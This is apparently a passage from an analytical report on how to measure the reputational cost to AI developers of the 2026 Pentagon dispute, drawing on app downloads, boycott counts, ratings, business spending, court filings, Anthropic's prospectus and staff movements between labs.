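The gains at Claude are easier to believe. Its downloads doubled in two days and its in-app revenue rose by 60%. If nearly all of its revenue on an ordinary day came from monthly renewals, the arithmetic above implies that about 3% more people subscribed. But Lee says that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, apparently worldwide. If the ratio was similar in the US, the 27% rise in Claude's daily users over three days was equal to less than half a percent of ChatGPT's daily users. Even if all of those additional users had left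 ChatGPT for good, the loss would not have been visible in ChatGPT's figures.

Claude had also been rising before the dispute. It was 124th in the US App Store on 28 January and in the twenties on 22 February, so most of its climb in rank to first place came before Hegseth's ultimatum, though the last twenty places take many more downloads than the first hundred. Sensor Tower and Appfigures disagree about the size and timing of the peak. Sensor Tower reports that Claude's downloads were up 51% on the Saturday and passed ChatGPT's for the first time on the Monday, while Appfigures reports that they were up 88% and already ahead on the Saturday. Tech Newsday reports that Similarweb, which put Claude's weekly downloads at about twenty times January's level, warned that factors other than the dispute may have contributed.

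### The boycott's own count

A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and move to other chatbots. It first claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, and about a week after OpenAI's Pentagon deal it claimed 2.5 million. The larger figure includes people who cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3% of the total.

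The count at least sets an upper limit on lost subscription revenue. If all 2.5 million people had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $25 billion in late February, so the loss would be 2.4% of that. If one in ten had cancelled, which may still be generous, the loss would be $60 million, or 0.24%. The limit covers only people the campaign counted, and others may have left uncounted.

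Platformer's reporter found about three dozen people at a QuitGPT protest outside OpenAI's offices, several of whom already used Claude and had no subscription to cancel. The protesters complained about data centres, billionaires and human extinction as well as the Pentagon deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people who were leaving ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports Trump. The Pentagon deal may have triggered some departures that had several causes, in which case it would be wrong to attribute all of them to the deal.

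### What happened after March

A reputational cost depends heavily on how long people stay away. A subscriber who leaves for a month costs OpenAI $20, and one who leaves for three years costs it $720. The available data series differ on how long the effect lasted.

| 2026 | January | February | March | April | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's share of chatbot referrals (Statcounter) | 0.92% | 1.37% | 2.91% | 2.66% | 2.3% |
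| ChatGPT's share of chatbot referrals (Statcounter) | 80.5% | 80.0% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 51.6% |
| Visits to Claude's website (Similarweb) | – | 290 million | 614 million | 824 million | 1.25 billion |

In Statcounter's data, the effect partly wore off. Statcounter's *Google Gemini overtakes Perplexity* (2026) reports that Claude's weekly share peaked at 3.6% in mid-March and dropped to 2.49% a week later. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) describes the episode as "news-driven adoption". But in the monthly data, Claude's share rose by 1.54 percentage points in March and fell by only 0.25 in April, so it kept about five-sixths of the increase.

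Similarweb's estimates show no reversal. Visits to Claude more than doubled in March and grew by another third in April, and Momentic's report shows them steady at around a billion a month from May to September. The two series need not conflict, because people can keep using Claude while clicking on fewer links. Where they do conflict, visits are the better guide to use. Statcounter's figure for ChatGPT fell by 29 points between September and October, while ChatGPT's share of visits moved by less than one point. Because Statcounter's series can move that much for reasons unrelated to use, a change of a quarter of a point is weak evidence of a change in use.

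Neither series shows whether the people who came in March were still there in April. New users could have replaced those who returned to ChatGPT. An analyst would have to follow the same individuals from month to month to find out. Sensor Tower sells data on retention and on how individuals use multiple apps, which might answer the question.

A lasting loss is even harder to find at ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 61.7% of visits in February. Its share fell sharply to 54.7% by April, but a share can fall because rivals grow. Combining these shares with Claude's visits gives about 5.4 billion visits to ChatGPT in February and 5.5 billion in April. Since February has only 28 days, visits per day fell by about 5%. The boycott probably explains little of this fall. Americans make about a fifth of the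 visits to ChatGPT, so if the backlash was mainly American, they would have had to cut their use by more than a quarter to account for all of it. Similarweb attributes most of ChatGPT's longer-run loss of share to the growth of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute.

Many people were probably multi-homing, or using several competing AI services at once, so they could shift work from one to another without cancelling anything. A ChatGPT user who installed Claude in March and now asks it half of their questions still counts as a ChatGPT user in every monthly total, and perhaps still pays for ChatGPT.

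Meanwhile ChatGPT kept growing. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) cites Sensor Tower's estimate that the app passed one billion monthly users in June, 62% more than a year before. By the end of September OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users across its apps and website, up from 900 million seven months earlier. That is an increase of about 1.4 million people a day, so losing all of QuitGPT's 2.5 million would have set growth back by less than two days. The effect of #DeleteUber was similarly hard to see in Uber's annual bookings, though on a smaller scale. ChatGPT may still have lost users to the scandal. It might have reached 1.22 billion without it, and no published figure could rule that out.

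### Ratings

An app's star rating looks like a direct measure of reputation. In both Apple's and Google's app stores, users can rate an app from one to five stars, with or without a written review. Apple shows the average of an app's ratings in each country and lets the developer reset it when a new version comes out. Google gives recent ratings more weight, using an unpublished formula.

Lee reports that after the Pentagon deal, one-star reviews of ChatGPT in the US App Store rose by 775% on Saturday, another 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday, when they reached just over 5,000. Working backwards from Monday's total gives about 860 reviews on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. The 775% jump, which newspapers repeated as evidence of a damaged reputation, was therefore an increase of about 380 reviews in a country where tens of millions of people had the app.

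So few reviews barely change the average. If N earlier ratings have an average of r, and n people then give one star, the new average is

(N × r + n) / (N + n)

With 5 million earlier ratings averaging 4.8, the roughly 6,300 one-star reviews from those three days lower the average by 0.005 stars. The same reviews would lower the average of an app with 10,000 ratings from 4.8 to about 3.3. Analysts should therefore count new reviews by day and ignore the published average, which depends mostly on how many ratings the app already had.

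Reviews are also easy to coordinate. Posting one is free and takes a minute, and reviewers don't have to be regular or paying users. In January 2021 the share-dealing app Robinhood stopped its customers from buying GameStop shares during a trading frenzy, and its rating on Google's store fell to about one star. Google deleted around 100,000 of the reviews. Over the same quarter the number of Robinhood accounts with money in them rose from 12.5 million to 18 million. The frenzy brought in many of those customers, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews, but they do show that an app can grow quickly while receiving a large number of one-star reviews.

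Five-star reviews may be more informative, because a campaign can't easily stop satisfied users from leaving them. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's five-star reviews fell by half over the weekend and by 42% on Monday, when use normally recovers. Users may have become disenchanted, but the same fall would occur if OpenAI had stopped prompting them for ratings. Developers control when their apps ask for ratings, and a company in a scandal has good reason to stop asking for a few days. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did so.

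Some of the angry users who give an app one star stop using it, but many keep using it. Other users quit without writing a review.

### Brand surveys

Surveys can reach people who never review an app, and can ask them directly whether they trust a company. The polling firm YouGov runs such surveys daily for many consumer brands. In *Beyond the Spike*, Pauwels, Hewett and colleagues (2025) used YouGov's scores to study 510 incidents at American fashion and restaurant chains between 2010 and 2015. For each incident, they took seven days of data on how many people had recently heard about the company, whether what they heard was good or bad, and what they thought of its reputation. They added press coverage and Twitter posts, sorted the resulting curves by shape, and tested which shapes were associated with a fall in the share price.

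The tone of press coverage varied widely across incidents. In 124 it dipped for a day and recovered at once, and in 250 it was unusually favourable on the day. Pauwels and colleagues identified incidents by looking for days with unusually heavy news, and the favourable coverage suggests that many were not scandals in the ordinary sense. The method could help distinguish a brief burst of attention from more serious reputational damage. But it tracks only the three days after an event, so it can't show whether a reputation recovers over months. Its final test also needs a share price, so applying it to OpenAI would require a different outcome.

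Surveys have their own noise. With 1,000 respondents before a scandal and 1,000 after it, the share who trust the company has to move by about 4.4 percentage points to pass the usual test:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 4.4%

A more serious problem is that opinions and behaviour can diverge. TechSpot's report on ChatGPT's billionth user notes that use of AI was growing while the public's opinion of it got worse. A survey could reveal a real loss of trust among users who nevertheless keep using the developer's product. By definition, the reputational cost would then be zero, at least until a rival offered those users an alternative.

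### Grok's sexualised images

In early January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some children, often by replying to photographs on the social network X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and several other governments opened investigations. This was a worse scandal than a disputed contract on almost any view, yet use of Grok appears to have risen. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that Grok's share of the chatbot app market was its highest yet, by Apptopia's estimate. According to the Similarweb data that Momentic uses, visits to Grok's website kept rising until March, when they peaked at 326 million.

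Grok had been growing fast for a year, so the scandal may have slowed its growth without stopping it. To measure any slowdown, an analyst needs a counterfactual estimate of how use would have changed without the scandal. The scandal may instead have increased use, because millions of people learned from it that Grok would make pictures its rivals would not, and some of them wanted such pictures. Visitors to Grok's site viewed an average of 21 pages per visit in February, compared with 9 in October. This is consistent with people browsing images, although Momentic warns that activity on the site other than chat distorts Grok's figures.

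By October, visits to Grok had dropped 37% from their peak, probably because it was losing ground to larger rivals. Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity were probably losing ground to them too. Between April and October, visits fell by 27% for Grok, 39% for Copilot and 43% for Perplexity, though neither Copilot nor Perplexity had a comparable scandal. This makes it less likely that Grok's decline was a delayed reaction, with people or their employers gradually deciding that they didn't want to be associated with it.

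The contrast with ChatGPT partly fits Armour and colleagues' work on fines. Most of the people harmed by Grok's images were not its customers, and the customers who made the images got what they asked for. But most of the people who objected to OpenAI's contract had no personal stake in it either, and some of them still left. One difference is that they had an obvious alternative, a rival that had refused the same work the day before and received wide press coverage for it.

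Any reputational cost to xAI is more likely to have come from advertisers, business customers and governments than from Grok's users. A scandal can even improve consumer figures. For several days in January, xAI responded to the outcry by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers. Anyone who subscribed to keep using it would have added to subscription revenue, the consumer measure closest to income.

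## Business spending and API use

Some developers earn only a small part of their revenue from consumers. Businesses provide about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, so a modest loss of trust among business customers could cost Anthropic more than a large consumer boycott.

Companies buy AI in two main ways. Some buy their staff subscriptions much like those sold to consumers. Others connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A bank's website could pass a customer's question to Claude through the API and show the reply under the bank's own name. The AI developer charges for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

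A company takes longer to leave a supplier than a consumer takes to delete an app. The company may have signed an annual contract. Its lawyers and security staff usually have to approve the replacement in a procurement review, and its engineers have to adjust and retest software they built for one model. Procurement reviews can also magnify a scandal's effect on sales, because a cautious legal department can block a purchase that the engineers want.

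How quickly losing customers reduces revenue depends on their contracts. Suppose customers who provide 10% of a developer's revenue decide to leave. If they all have annual contracts that expire evenly through the year, revenue falls by only 0.8% in the first month. If they pay by use with no minimum, it can fall by the full 10% at once. Anthropic is closer to the second case. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many customers had made no long-term commitment.

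### Customers, tokens and dollars

For API sales,

revenue = customers × tokens per customer × price per token

Card and invoice panels count customers, routing services count tokens, and company accounts give revenue. Customers, tokens and revenue can move in different directions, as in this invented example of a developer and its only rival.

| | Tokens sold (trillion) | Price per million tokens | Revenue ($ million) | Token share | Revenue share |
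| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, before | 40 | $5 | 200 | 40% | 40% |
| Rival, before | 60 | $5 | 300 | 60% | 60% |
| Developer, after | 90 | $2 | 180 | 60% | 37.5% |
| Rival, after | 60 | $5 | 300 | 40% | 62.5% |

Between the two periods the developer has a scandal, loses some customers and cuts its price by 60%. Its remaining customers start using agents, which work through long tasks on their own. Agents reread files and their own earlier steps, so a single task can use many times as many tokens as a chat. The developer's token share rises by half even though its revenue falls by 10%. If it cut the price to keep customers who no longer trusted it, the cut is a reputational cost, but it would appear as growth in token counts.

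### Card and invoice payments

Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays invoices for businesses, can see which AI developers its customers pay. The monthly Ramp AI Index gives the percentage of these businesses that paid each developer. It covers more than 50,000 businesses, all in the United States, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). The March figures below come from Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) and the April figures from Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

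| Share of businesses paying, 2026 | February | March | April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 24.4% | 30.6% | 34.4% |
| OpenAI | about 35.4% | 35.2% | 32.3% |
| Any AI supplier | – | 50.4% | 50.6% |

OpenAI's February figure is calculated from the 11-point gap that Ramp reported. With 50,000 businesses, sampling error on a monthly change is at most about 0.6 percentage points, which could explain OpenAI's small dip in March but not its larger drop in April.

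March was the first full month after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon and the government's action against Anthropic. Anthropic gained 6.3 points that month while OpenAI lost almost nothing, so either most of the new Anthropic customers who already paid OpenAI kept doing so, or OpenAI replaced the customers it lost. In April OpenAI lost 2.9 points, or 8% of its paying businesses in the panel. Some companies could have decided to leave in March and waited for their subscriptions to run out. But Anthropic had been gaining for a year, and its February gain, nearly all of which came before these events, was also a record. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, noted frequent outages and usage limits at Anthropic that spring, which would have reduced its April gain.

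Kharazian concluded that businesses had "shrugged" off the government's threat. That is probably right for the average business on Ramp, but the threat targeted defence contractors, which the index does not report separately.

Start-ups also make up a much larger share of the panel than of the economy. Ramp reports that 80% of its venture-backed businesses pay for AI, compared with 64% of those owned by private equity and 45% of the rest. The overall figure is 50.4%, so venture-backed businesses can make up at most about 15% of the panel. Even a share well below that would be heavy over-representation, since venture investors back fewer than 1% of American companies. Among the panel's venture-backed businesses, Anthropic was already ahead in March, by 66% to 59%.

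The index counts each business once, whether it spends $20 or $20 million. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least $10 million in the year to September 2026. Losing one of them would cost Anthropic as much as losing over 40,000 consumers who pay $20 a month, but would lower its share in the index by 0.002 percentage points if that customer were in Ramp's panel. Ramp can also miss Claude use that a company buys through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, because the company pays Amazon or Google rather than Anthropic.

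Multi-homing is even more common among businesses than the consumer data suggested. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the businesses that pay Anthropic or OpenAI pay both. If that figure is for April, about 23% of all businesses in the panel paid both, including seven in ten of OpenAI's customers. Any of these businesses could have moved most of its work to Claude after the Pentagon deal while keeping a few ChatGPT subscriptions, and the index would have shown no loss for OpenAI. Ramp knows how much each business pays, so it could calculate each developer's share of spending among businesses that pay both. That share would be a much more sensitive measure of trust than the number of customers.

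### Routing services and surveys

OpenRouter lets software developers reach many companies' models through one account, and publishes how many tokens each model handles. Its users can switch models by changing a line of code, so their reaction to a scandal should appear in the token counts within days. But these users chose a service designed for switching, and large companies with their own contracts have less reason to use it.

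According to Axios, twelve models ranked above OpenAI's on OpenRouter in February 2026. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax was first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fifth. In Ramp's data for the same month, more businesses paid OpenAI than Anthropic, so a low rank on OpenRouter does not imply a small business. OpenRouter also ranks individual models, which lowers the position of a developer whose customers are spread over several versions. Because the Pentagon deal came on 27 February, these figures cannot show any reaction to it and are useful only as a baseline. An analyst would need daily token counts for March and each model's price to convert any change into dollars.

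Surveys can collect buyers' reasons, which payment data don't contain. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of almost 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% said that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The margin of error is about three percentage points if the respondents are typical of AI buyers. The survey counts companies, not their spending, so it can't show the size of any loss. Disappointing savings are also a reason to spend less that is unrelated to trust. Kharazian gives the similar example of Uber, whose technology chief had announced that the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026. If a company like that cuts its spending shortly after a scandal, an analyst who sees only the payments could easily blame the scandal. To measure reputational cost, a survey would have to ask companies that reduced their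 spending why they did so, and some would still give a more respectable reason than the real one.

### Revenue that companies disclose

Until a developer publishes accounts, outsiders usually see its revenue only as an annualised figure, or run rate. InterCapital puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion early in the second quarter of 2026 and $47 billion in late May. A price cut lowers revenue immediately, but a burst of heavy use by agents raises it, and annualising assumes that the burst will last all year.

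Developers also count sales through cloud services differently. When a customer pays $100 for a model on a cloud service that keeps $20, a developer reporting gross revenue records $100 and a $20 expense, while one reporting net revenue records $80. INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch* says that Anthropic reports gross and OpenAI reports net of Microsoft's share. A change in either company's revenue is still informative if its mix of direct and cloud sales stays the same. But if a $100 customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and both sell through a cloud service on these terms, OpenAI's revenue falls by $80 and Anthropic's rises by $100.

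### What Anthropic's executives told the court

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic sued to overturn the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Finance chief Krishna Rao, commercial chief Paul Smith and public-sector head Thiyagu Ramasamy described the damage in sworn statements. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their main claims.

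| Business affected | Amount | Status in March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current and expected Pentagon contracts | over $150 million a year | Immediate loss expected |
| A partner's project for the US Food and Drug Administration | over $100 million in expected revenue | Partner had switched to a rival model |
| Talks with financial institutions | about $180 million | Disrupted |
| One contract | $15 million | Paused |
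| A financial technology company's contract | $10 million | Cut to $5 million |
| Anthropic's whole business in 2026 | "multiple billions of dollars" | Possible |

Smith added that more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. These inquiries suggest that procurement departments had begun to ask questions, but they don't show that customers had cancelled. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case, found that three deals had been cancelled and others delayed, according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*.

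These statements are the only direct public evidence of business customers leaving a frontier developer over a dispute about safety. Losing the Pentagon's own contracts is a reputational cost, but losing the Food and Drug Administration project probably isn't, because Trump's ban covered every federal agency and the partner needed another model however much it trusted Claude.

Private customers are harder to classify. On 27 February Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this as a ban even on business unrelated to the military. The government's lawyer later took a much narrower position, agreeing that contractors would not lose their military work for using Claude elsewhere, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern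 District of California's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. A bank with a military contract that paused its talks in early March may have been unsure only about the law, not about Anthropic. The financial technology company that halved its contract blamed the "situation" with the Pentagon, which could mean legal uncertainty or doubts about Anthropic.

Rao's estimate depends heavily on this uncertainty, because Rao adjusted it for how likely each customer was to take what Rao called a maximal reading of the government's actions. In simplified form,

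expected loss = sum over customers of q × R

where R is a customer's spending and q is the chance that it takes the widest reading and leaves. If customers with some connection to the military spend $8 billion a year and q is 40%, the expected loss is $3.2 billion. If q is 5%, it is $400 million. The lawyer's concession must have lowered q for any customer that heard about it, without changing anyone's opinion of Anthropic.

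Anthropic also had a reason to estimate high. To get a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a measure while the case continues, a company must show that it will otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair. Larger losses make that easier to show. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that the company cited the possible loss of billions when it asked Lin to act quickly. The executives were under oath, so they are unlikely to have invented deals, but they could choose which deals to describe and which assumptions to use for the rest of the estimate. The losses Smith described add up to roughly $300 million even if every paused or disrupted deal eventually fell through, so most of the "multiple billions" is a forecast. An executive talking to investors has a reason to estimate low instead, and Anthropic was raising money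 that spring.

Lin granted the injunction in late March, writing that the government's measures "would cripple Anthropic". The injunction offers a rough way to separate losses caused by the government's order from losses of trust. Customers who had left because of the order could return once the court suspended it, while those who had stopped trusting Anthropic would have stayed away. An analyst with a list of the paused deals could check how many resumed in April. The test would be imperfect because the injunction did not cover a parallel designation that Anthropic was fighting in another court, and a nervous customer might well have waited for that case too.

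### Checking the estimates against the prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 and updated on 2 November, makes it possible to check earlier estimates. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reported a first-quarter figure and a second-quarter projection that Anthropic had given investors. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, cites press reports for the third quarter. In June, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave its own estimates of customer numbers and retention. The prospectus figures come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

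| | Earlier figure | Prospectus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, first quarter | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Customers worth over $1 million a year | over 1,000 (June) | over 1,900 (September) |
| Net revenue retention | 140–170% | about 900% |

The revenue figures were accurate to within about 6%, but at least the first two came from Anthropic itself, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what outsiders can work out on their own. If monthly revenue grew at a steady percentage rate between the reported dates, the run rates imply about $4.4 billion for the first quarter and, extrapolated to the end of June, about $11 billion for the second. Both are within 10% of the published revenue. That is accurate enough to follow the company's growth, but not to detect a scandal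 that cost it 5% of its revenue.

PitchBook's retention estimate was much further from the true figure. Net revenue retention is what a group of existing customers spends now as a percentage of what they spent a year earlier, so 900% means they spend nine times as much. PitchBook called its lower figure conservative and may have defined retention differently, but a different definition could hardly explain so wide a gap. The true figure is also a poor guide to lost trust. If retention would have been 1,000% but a tenth of those customers left, it would be 900%, which would still look like very strong loyalty. Gross retention, which ignores increases and counts only reductions in existing customers' spending, would be far more useful for measuring reputational cost.

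Ramp's index correctly showed Anthropic growing but missed most of the growth. Anthropic's share of businesses in Ramp's panel rose by 41% between February and April, while its revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter to the second. If its total number of customers grew at the same rate as in the panel, average spending per customer must have risen by more than 70%.

Revenue grew by 144% in the quarter after the dispute, but this does not necessarily contradict Rao's forecast, because the injunction had by then suspended most of the measures whose effects Rao was forecasting. Growth that fast would also make a large loss hard to detect. If the dispute cost Anthropic $1 billion in the second quarter, revenue would otherwise have grown by 165%, and nobody had a forecast precise enough to distinguish between the two rates.

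Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz mainly blames the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's, along with data retention problems and possibly a seasonal dip. Williams suggests that demand for the programming tool Claude Code may have been nearing saturation. A second government order may also have contributed. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Claude models, and Anthropic disabled them for all its customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Any sales lost while the models were unavailable are a direct cost of the order. Sales lost afterwards because customers had decided Claude was too unreliable would be a reputational cost, even though Anthropic had not chosen to switch the models off. Quarterly totals don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

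The prospectus also discusses reputation directly. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes its warning that the company "may experience material revenue losses" because of the government's actions in February. Such actions could also cause "significant reputational harm", including worse opinions of the company among customers, partners, staff and investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection. Demands for contractual protection would not appear in any of the data sources above. A customer who stays at the same price but makes Anthropic liable for more still imposes a real cost, much like an investor who accepts an old valuation in return for a guarantee.

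US law requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. But a company is much more likely to be sued for leaving out a risk that materialises than for including one that does not, so lawyers tend to include everything, which limits how much weight such warnings deserve. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that warnings about government policy are routine. Anthropic's is more specific than most, since it names the events. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies revised their filings to refer to a particular AI incident in only about 1% of cases. Even so, Anthropic warns only that it "may" lose revenue, eight months after the events and with two full quarters of results available. Its managers may have been unable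 to separate the loss from overall growth, even with access to every customer's account.

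## Staff departures, hiring and pay

If a developer loses trust by breaking a safety commitment, its employees may be the first to leave. They may have known for months before the press reported it, which is how customers usually find out, because they ran the safety tests or noticed that no one had. They can also leave quickly, since a researcher with an offer from a rival doesn't need the procurement review that a customer may need to switch suppliers.

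The best researchers are scarce, so losing them hurts a developer. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a few received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and that one OpenAI investor thinks chief executives must prioritise safety to keep such people. Some also chose their employer for its stated mission. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They knew that AI was risky when they joined, and 不懂经 concludes that what changed was their trust in the companies and their leaders. Eight people willing to talk to a magazine are not a representative sample, but a measure of reputational cost should capture departures motivated by lost trust.

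Staff can also press for changes without leaving. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised, and that employees say they helped move the company towards supporting regulation. (OpenAI says it bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology.) If a company makes concessions to keep staff who trust it less, those concessions are a cost that counts of departures don't include.

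### The measures

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Departure rate | Leavers in a period divided by average headcount | Usually includes people the company dismissed |
| Retention | Share of recruits still there after a fixed period, such as two years | Results arrive late |
| Flow ratio | Moves from lab A to lab B divided by moves from B to A | Depends on each lab's size and hiring |
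| Offer acceptance | Offers accepted divided by offers made | Leaves out people who never applied |
| Pay premium | Extra pay needed to hire or keep someone | Outsiders rarely see the offers |

The flow ratio needs the most care because it depends on the relative size of the labs. Suppose lab A has 4,000 staff and lab B has 1,000, and in one year 80 people move from A to B and 10 move from B to A. The raw ratio is 8 to 1, but A has four times as many people who could leave. Dividing each flow by the headcount of the lab it came from gives 2% for A and 1% for B, a ratio of 2 to 1.

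That correction goes too far if the larger lab also has more jobs to fill. Suppose A hired 2,000 people that year and B hired 1,000. If people who changed labs had no preference between them, the ratio would be

neutral ratio = (staff at A × hires at B) / (staff at B × hires at A)

Here the neutral ratio is 2, and the observed ratio is four times as high, so the corrected preference for B is 4 to 1. If both labs hired the same number of people per existing employee, the neutral ratio would be 1 and the raw ratio would need no correction. After a scandal at A, an analyst should look for a rise in the corrected ratio, because a high level could mean only that B has always paid more.

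Small numbers make such ratios very uncertain. If 16 people had moved one way and 2 the other, the raw ratio would still be 8:1, but its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2:1 to 70:1.

### Sources of error

Most outside estimates come from LinkedIn profiles. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) uses them to estimate retention at AI labs, and Revelio Labs sells similar data to researchers and investors. People often update their profiles late. Suppose 100 people leave a lab in March, and 40 of them have updated their profiles by the end of April and 80 by the end of June. An analyst who compared March with earlier months at the end of April would miss 60 of the March departures, and might conclude that fewer people than usual had left after a scandal.

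Job titles are unreliable too. When Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI in March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) called her the company's hardware and robotics chief. OpenAI replied that she had handled hardware and operations within the robotics division and was not a researcher. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) described her as a "member of technical staff", a title that AI labs give to both junior engineers and famous scientists. A dataset that sorts people by title could count her as a researcher, a manager or neither.

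Employer reviews on sites such as Glassdoor cover people who stay as well as those who leave. But Sockin and Sojourner (2020), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, found that negative information is relatively scarce there, although job seekers find it the most helpful, and that people who provide it are more likely to hide parts of their identity. When reviewers hide their job titles to protect themselves, readers can't tell whether a complaint came from the safety team or the sales team.

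Public resignations have a date and often a stated reason. They are a selective record, though, because some companies have made departing staff choose between criticising them and keeping their money. 不懂经 reports that a company may require employees to agree not to disparage it if they want to keep shares they have already earned. Someone who signs may leave for the same reason as a public critic, but outsiders will see only that the person's online profile has changed.

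### Retention and flows at the main labs

The newest figures on staff movement come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results. In the table below, the retention figures come from SignalFire's May 2025 report and the last two columns from Zeki. The annual departure rates are calculated from retention; for example, if 67% of recruits remain after two years, about 18% leave each year.

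| | Two-year retention | Implied departures per year | Hires per leaver | Annual headcount growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) | – |

Meta's retention figure covers the whole company because its AI laboratory has no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire left out xAI because the company was too new. The public evidence on xAI is mostly a count of founder departures. Six of the twelve founders had left by mid-February 2026, three in the weeks after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. But one of those three cited illness, and xAI was merging with SpaceX at the time.

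The retention figures reported by Fortune (2025) cover people hired at least two years earlier, when Anthropic was a small company, not people hired over the previous two years, as the article said. If SignalFire followed 150 Anthropic recruits, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind could then easily be due to chance, although its 13-point lead over OpenAI probably is not. Gergely (2026), in *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2*, still ranked Anthropic first in June 2026. SignalFire (2026) gives no retention by lab in its latest report, but it reports that about 9% of engineers at twelve large technology companies leave each year, which is a useful baseline.

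Zeki's ratio of hires to leavers depends as much on hiring as on departures. A lab that loses 10% of its staff a year has a ratio of 2 if it hires 20%, and 16 if it hires 160%. Dividing headcount growth by one less than this ratio gives a rough departure rate, about 7% of the initial staff at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. These rates are close to those implied by retention figures, even though the two sources cover different groups of people in different years.

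SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. Its wording leaves unclear whether these ratios compare numbers of people or rates per employee. If they compare numbers of people, Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction for hiring speed. Adding departures to growth suggests that Anthropic hired about 1.3 times as many people per existing employee as OpenAI did, and about four times as many as DeepMind. Dividing by these figures lowers the ratios to about 6 to 1 for OpenAI and 3 to 1 for DeepMind, so fast hiring explains much of DeepMind's apparent losses to Anthropic but little of OpenAI's. If the ratios compare rates, the true preference for Anthropic was probably stronger than they suggest, because the larger labs had more jobs to fill.

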